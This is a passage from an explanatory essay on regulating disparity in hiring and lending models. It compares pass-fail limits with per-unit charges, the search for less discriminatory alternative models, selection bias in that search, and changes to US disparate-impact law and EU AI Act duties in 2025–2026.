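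Much of this dispute depends on what the rule-maker intended the limit to do. The four-fifths figure was meant to help enforcement staff sort cases, whereas Meta and the Justice Department negotiated their coverage targets as the definition of compliance. A rule-maker can prevent the dispute by stating in advance what a pass settles. For example, a pass could rule out a fine for the measured gap but still allow a claim that the firm's test data were misleading.

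How much the developer gains from the remaining disparity also matters. The 57th swap would have reduced predicted value by 57 points, and a developer can fairly answer that nobody required it. That defence is much weaker if another model was just as accurate and had half the gap, because the extra harm gained the developer nothing.

### The objection that adjusting outcomes is itself discrimination

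Some US lawyers object to the tuning itself, regardless of where it stops. The fullest official version of this argument is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, argues that employers who can be liable for unequal results alone will make decisions based on race to avoid being sued.

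Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department held a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because the city had no "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would have lost such a lawsuit. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further than the Court and considers even a neutral-looking change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, if A and B were racial groups, the 56 people from group A who lost their places to the swaps would be victims of discrimination.

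Some kinds of tuning have a good defense. The New Haven firefighters had already taken the exam, and the city knew who would lose. The Court added in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A developer who chooses between two finished models before anyone applies is arguably designing a test. A developer whose program uses each applicant's race to decide whom to swap has a much weaker defense. But the Office of Legal Counsel's argument depends on motive, so it could also apply to the choice between models. The Court left open whether even a well-founded fear of liability could justify race-based steps under the Constitution.

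The objection has little force against limits on harm. Nobody is legally entitled to dangerous answers from a chatbot, so a developer can reduce them as far as it likes.

### A fixed penalty compared with a rising charge

With a pass-or-fail penalty, a developer gains nothing by going below the limit. A regulator that wants smaller gaps can instead charge for each unit of gap, as some governments charge for each tonne of pollution.

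Suppose a high-gain developer earns 100*g* − 250*g*² from a gap *g*, in thousands of dollars. The first part of the gap is worth the most because removing the last of it requires the most expensive swaps. Without any rule, the developer widens the gap until a little more would earn nothing, which happens when

$$100-500g=0,\quad\text{so}\quad g=0.20$$

A gap of 0.20 earns the developer 10, compared with 7.5 at a gap of 0.10. If exceeding 0.10 is sure to bring a penalty of more than 2.5, the developer will therefore choose a gap of exactly 0.10. A smaller penalty won't change the gap, because the developer will pay it and stay at 0.20. With a charge of 60 per unit of gap instead, the developer keeps 40*g* − 250*g*², which is highest at a gap of 0.08.

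A low-gain developer earns only 40*g* − 250*g*² before any penalty or charge. Without any rule, it chooses a gap of 0.08, so it can ignore the fixed penalty. With the charge, it would lose money on any gap, so it reduces the gap to zero. The table also includes a lower charge and shows earnings after any charge.

| Rule | High-gain developer's gap | Its earnings | Low-gain developer's gap | Its earnings |
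|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 10.0 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Penalty of more than 2.5 above 0.10 | 0.10 | 7.5 | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Charge of 60 per unit | 0.08 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge of 25 per unit | 0.15 | 5.6 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The charge of 25 reduces the two gaps by 0.10 in total, as the fixed penalty does, but it wastes less because each developer makes the cheapest part of the reduction. Excluding payments to the regulator, the developers lose 1.25 between them instead of 2.5. Economists usually favour charges for this reason. But the high-gain developer's applicants face a gap of 0.15, and another firm's gap of 0.03 doesn't help them. If the rule-maker thinks everyone is entitled to a gap of no more than 0.10, only the limit provides that.

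To set a charge, a regulator has to price each unit of the gap. The price should depend on how many people the model affects, since a gap of 0.10 means 10 fewer selections among 100 applicants from group B and 1,000 fewer among 10,000. The regulator also has to charge for harm to every group it cares about, or developers will shift the harm to groups for which there is no charge.

It then has to measure the size of each gap, not just which side of the limit it is on. Sampling error becomes less serious in one respect, because an error of 0.02 changes the bill by 1.2, whereas near a fixed limit it can decide whether the developer pays the full penalty or nothing. But when the true gap is close to zero, chance differences look like real gaps. With 1,000 people per group, a model that treats the groups identically would show an average gap of about 0.017, counting gaps in either direction, and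 its developer would owe about 1. Because the bill hardly changes as the true gap approaches zero, the low-gain developer would stop narrowing the true gap at about 0.016.

A charge also makes deception more profitable. Under the fixed penalty, the high-gain developer could gain 2.5 by running the untuned model and hiding its gap. Under the charge of 60, it could gain 8.4 by reporting a gap of zero. A regulator that uses a charge therefore needs stronger checks on every developer's evidence, because even a firm far from any limit saves money by understating its gap.

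The regulator could combine the two by charging 60 per unit only for the part of the gap above 0.10. At 0.10, a further unit of gap is worth only 50 to the high-gain developer, so it would still stop there. A developer that failed narrowly would pay little, and the charge would grow with the size of the failure. In the United States, this version would probably also be easier to defend than a charge that starts at zero, which a firm could avoid only by selecting every group at the same rate. That is close to the racial quota that the Office of Legal Counsel objects to.

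### Why equally accurate models can have different gaps

Neither kind of penalty shows whether a developer could have reduced the gap without making the model perform worse. US courts consider a similar question in the last of the three steps of a disparate-impact case. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice disproportionately screens out a group. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, which is a practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. According to Raghavan and Kim, very few plaintiffs win this way.

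Such alternatives are common because overall accuracy depends on how many mistakes a model makes, not on who suffers from them. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 from A and 400 from B would do the job well. Two models each make 200 mistakes.

| | Group A | Group B | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lopsided model:** good applicants rejected | 0 | 100 | |
| Weak applicants selected | 100 | 0 | |
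| Total selected | 600 | 300 | 0.30 |
| **Even model:** good applicants rejected | 50 | 50 | |
| Weak applicants selected | 50 | 50 | |
| Total selected | 500 | 400 | 0.10 |

Both models are 90% accurate and select 900 people. An employer that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer the even one.

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that a model with a disparate impact almost always has an equally accurate alternative whose disparate impact is smaller. Equally accurate models can use different inputs or combine the same inputs differently. Each of the many choices a developer makes while building a model rules out other models, and a developer that doesn't check for disparities along the way will probably never find the fairer ones.

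Black and colleagues therefore want the law to require firms to search for these alternatives before using a model in hiring, housing or lending. In court, a firm defending a model with a disparate impact would have to show that it had made a reasonable search. They also propose regulations that would require firms to search and to adopt what they find. They put the duty on firms because developers already build and compare many models, while a rejected applicant usually lacks the data even to detect the disparity. When they wrote, no court had ruled on whether such a duty exists.

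### How to run a search and when to stop

A basic search could go as follows.

1. Write down the lowest acceptable performance, the measure of disparity, and how much performance the firm would give up for a smaller gap.
2. Build candidates by varying the choices that go into a model, such as its inputs, the outcome it predicts, the type of model and the random seed.
3. Measure every candidate on data that played no part in training it. Discard those that perform too poorly, and choose the one with the smallest gap among the rest.
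4. Test the chosen model once on new data, and keep a record of all the others.

Simple methods can find a less discriminatory model. In *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) randomly generated alternative models of the same type. In some of their tests, this reduced the disparity on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance.

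Searching brings diminishing returns. If all the candidates come from the same random process, the 101st has a 1 in 101 chance of beating the best of the first 100. Searching also selects models that were lucky on the test data, which Black, Gillis and Hall call d-hacking. Suppose equally accurate models have true gaps that average 0.15 and typically vary by 0.02, and that measurement errors are independent, with a standard error of 0.022. Choosing the model with the smallest measured gap would give these results on average.

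| Models tried | Measured gap of the chosen model | Its true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.129 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.116 |
| 1,000 | 0.054 | 0.106 |

The search lowers the true gap to well below 0.15, but it lowers the measured gap faster, so the more thoroughly a developer searches, the more its own figures understate the true gap. The model it chooses from 1,000 would even meet the stricter requirement of 0.064 from the margin example, although its true gap exceeds the 0.10 limit. The effect would be smaller for candidates that share a test set and make similar decisions. A regulator that requires a search should therefore judge the chosen model only by the new test in step 4.

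In this example, the first 100 models reduced the true gap by 0.034, and the next 900 by only 0.010. A regulator could set a search budget in advance, such as 100 candidates covering at least three types of model, and let the developer stop once the budget is used up. For a model that takes weeks to train, 100 candidates would be far too expensive, and the developer would have to search among smaller versions or adjust the finished model.

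### Formal limits on the duty

Laufer and colleagues show why a regulator cannot require the least discriminatory model. One mathematical limit is that a gap can be unavoidable above a certain accuracy. In the example above, a perfect model would select 500 people from A and 400 from B, a gap of 0.10. Each mistake can change the gap by at most 0.001, so removing it takes at least 100 mistakes. Any model that is more than 95% accurate on these 2,000 people must therefore have some gap. In general, this accuracy cutoff depends only on how many people in each group would succeed and how many would fail.

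Computation also limits the search for a better model. Even if a developer knew the exact distribution of applicants and outcomes, the problem would be "NP-hard", meaning that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time. A firm can show that it looked for a better model, but it usually can't prove that none exists.

Once a model has been in use for a year, a plaintiff can often find an alternative that would have had a smaller gap among that year's applicants, even if nobody could have identified it beforehand. Comparing models only on the data the firm had at the time doesn't solve this problem, because the plaintiff could propose a model that has memorised those data and would perform badly on anyone else.

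Laufer and colleagues would instead ask whether the firm's search was reasonable. A firm may choose the candidate with the best measured trade-off between performance and disparity without having to predict the future. A plaintiff may still ask why the firm developed a model on data from one country and used it in another. Whether the firm should have tried a more complex type of model depends on the case.

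The last limit is that a less discriminatory alternative may not benefit the disadvantaged group. A lender that approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B might switch to a model that approves 20% and 15%. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 5, and profit stays the same if the loans it stops making only broke even. The new model is a less discriminatory alternative by the usual definition, even though both groups get fewer loans. A rule-maker can exclude such levelling down by requiring that the disadvantaged group's selection rate not fall.

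### Showing that an alternative exists

In US courts, the plaintiff generally has to prove that a better alternative exists. A rejected applicant who tried to prove this directly might have to train a rival to a company's largest model without the company's data or computers. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* proposes showing that a better model exists without building it.

The method estimates a curve called the Pareto frontier, which gives the best performance any model can achieve at each parity gap. If the company's model is well short of the curve, a better model exists. The paper derives a formula for how the curve changes with model size and the amount of training data. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula to their results, and extrapolates to a model as large as the company's. This requires the test data, a small sample of the company's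 training data, and estimates of the size of the company's model and the amount of data it was trained on. The company has to supply all of these except the test data, but it can keep the model itself secret.

The formula gives a cautious estimate of what is achievable, so a model that performs worse than the curve is evidence that an alternative exists, while a model that does better may or may not have one. The paper's only tests of the formula so far are small experiments on synthetic data, with one measure of performance and one of fairness, so a judge might reasonably hesitate to rely on it in a dispute about a real hiring system. Developers could also use the curve to decide when to stop searching, since a model close to it has little room to improve on one measure without getting worse on the other.

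After a narrow pass, a regulator could first ask for the record of the firm's search for alternative models. If the record shows an equally accurate model with a clearly smaller gap, the firm should explain why it didn't use that model. If the firm never searched, the regulator could require a search within a fixed budget. Otherwise, the regulator can close the case. The outcome will probably depend on how the developer reached the limit. If a developer used an optimiser to find the most accurate model within a binding limit, no other model it considered has a smaller gap and equal accuracy, at least on the developer's own data. A vendor that removed inputs until the ratio reached 0.82 may have missed such a model.

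### US law in December 2026

Since 2025, the federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The department says the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion helps carry out Executive Order 14281, in which President Trump rejected much of this liability.

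The Office of Legal Counsel would still allow some disparate-impact claims under Title VII, treating unequal results as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, but it would make each step of a case harder for the plaintiff. The plaintiff would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity. The employer would only have to show that the practice was a reasonable way to pursue a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. Any alternative practice the plaintiff proposed would have to be equally effective, taking its cost into account, and would fail if its cost or effectiveness was "reasonably debatable". An extrapolated curve would probably not be strong enough evidence to meet that standard.

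A firm that searches for fairer models could therefore face legal risk whether or not it adopts one. The office accepts that refusing an alternative with no drawbacks suggests discrimination, so a search record could become evidence against a firm that ignored what it found. But if the firm adopts the alternative to change the racial balance, that could also count as discrimination under the office's reasoning. The EEOC's 1979 guidelines on affirmative action had allowed employers to act against a likely adverse impact, but the agency rescinded them effective 6 July 2026. Employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defence, as Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains.

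Federal agencies have begun removing the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, from their regulations. The government's personnel office, OPM, has removed them from its rules for federal hiring but still requires selection methods to be job-related and professionally developed. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the change is effective 31 July and should have little practical effect on private employers. The EEOC's version matters more to them, and the National Law Review reports that the agency's regulatory agenda includes a proposal to rescind it. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. No final rescission appears to be public as of early December.

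If courts agree with the Office of Legal Counsel that the Guidelines' validation requirement is unlawful, employers will have less reason to aim for the four-fifths threshold, because they would no longer have to validate their selection procedures if they missed it.

Lenders face a similar change. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to state that the Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026, though the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading.

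Regulators may also have less data. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers and unions to report the demographic make-up of their workforces or members. These reports help show which employers' workforces differ sharply from others in the same industry, though they don't contain selection rates.

None of this repeals the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the June opinion doesn't remove private or state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. A firm that passes an audit in 2026 is therefore less likely to face action from a federal agency, but a rejected applicant can still sue it.

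Some states have added their own rules. California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions, which took effect in October 2025, make anti-bias testing relevant to both discrimination claims and defences. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded, so a narrow pass is useful evidence for an employer but does not decide the case. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one.

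### EU law and the draft bias standard

The EU's AI Act sets no numerical limit on disparity. It classes most hiring and credit-scoring software as high-risk. Developers of high-risk software must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. These duties now apply from December 2027.

European standards bodies are writing a standard on managing bias, known in draft as prEN 18283. Under the Act, a developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, developers can use the draft to prepare, but they can't cite it as proof that they comply.

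The presumption would cover only the AI Act. The EU's equality directives separately prohibit indirect discrimination, where a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Even if a developer followed the standard closely, a firm using its model could lose a discrimination case because another model would have done the job as well with less harm.
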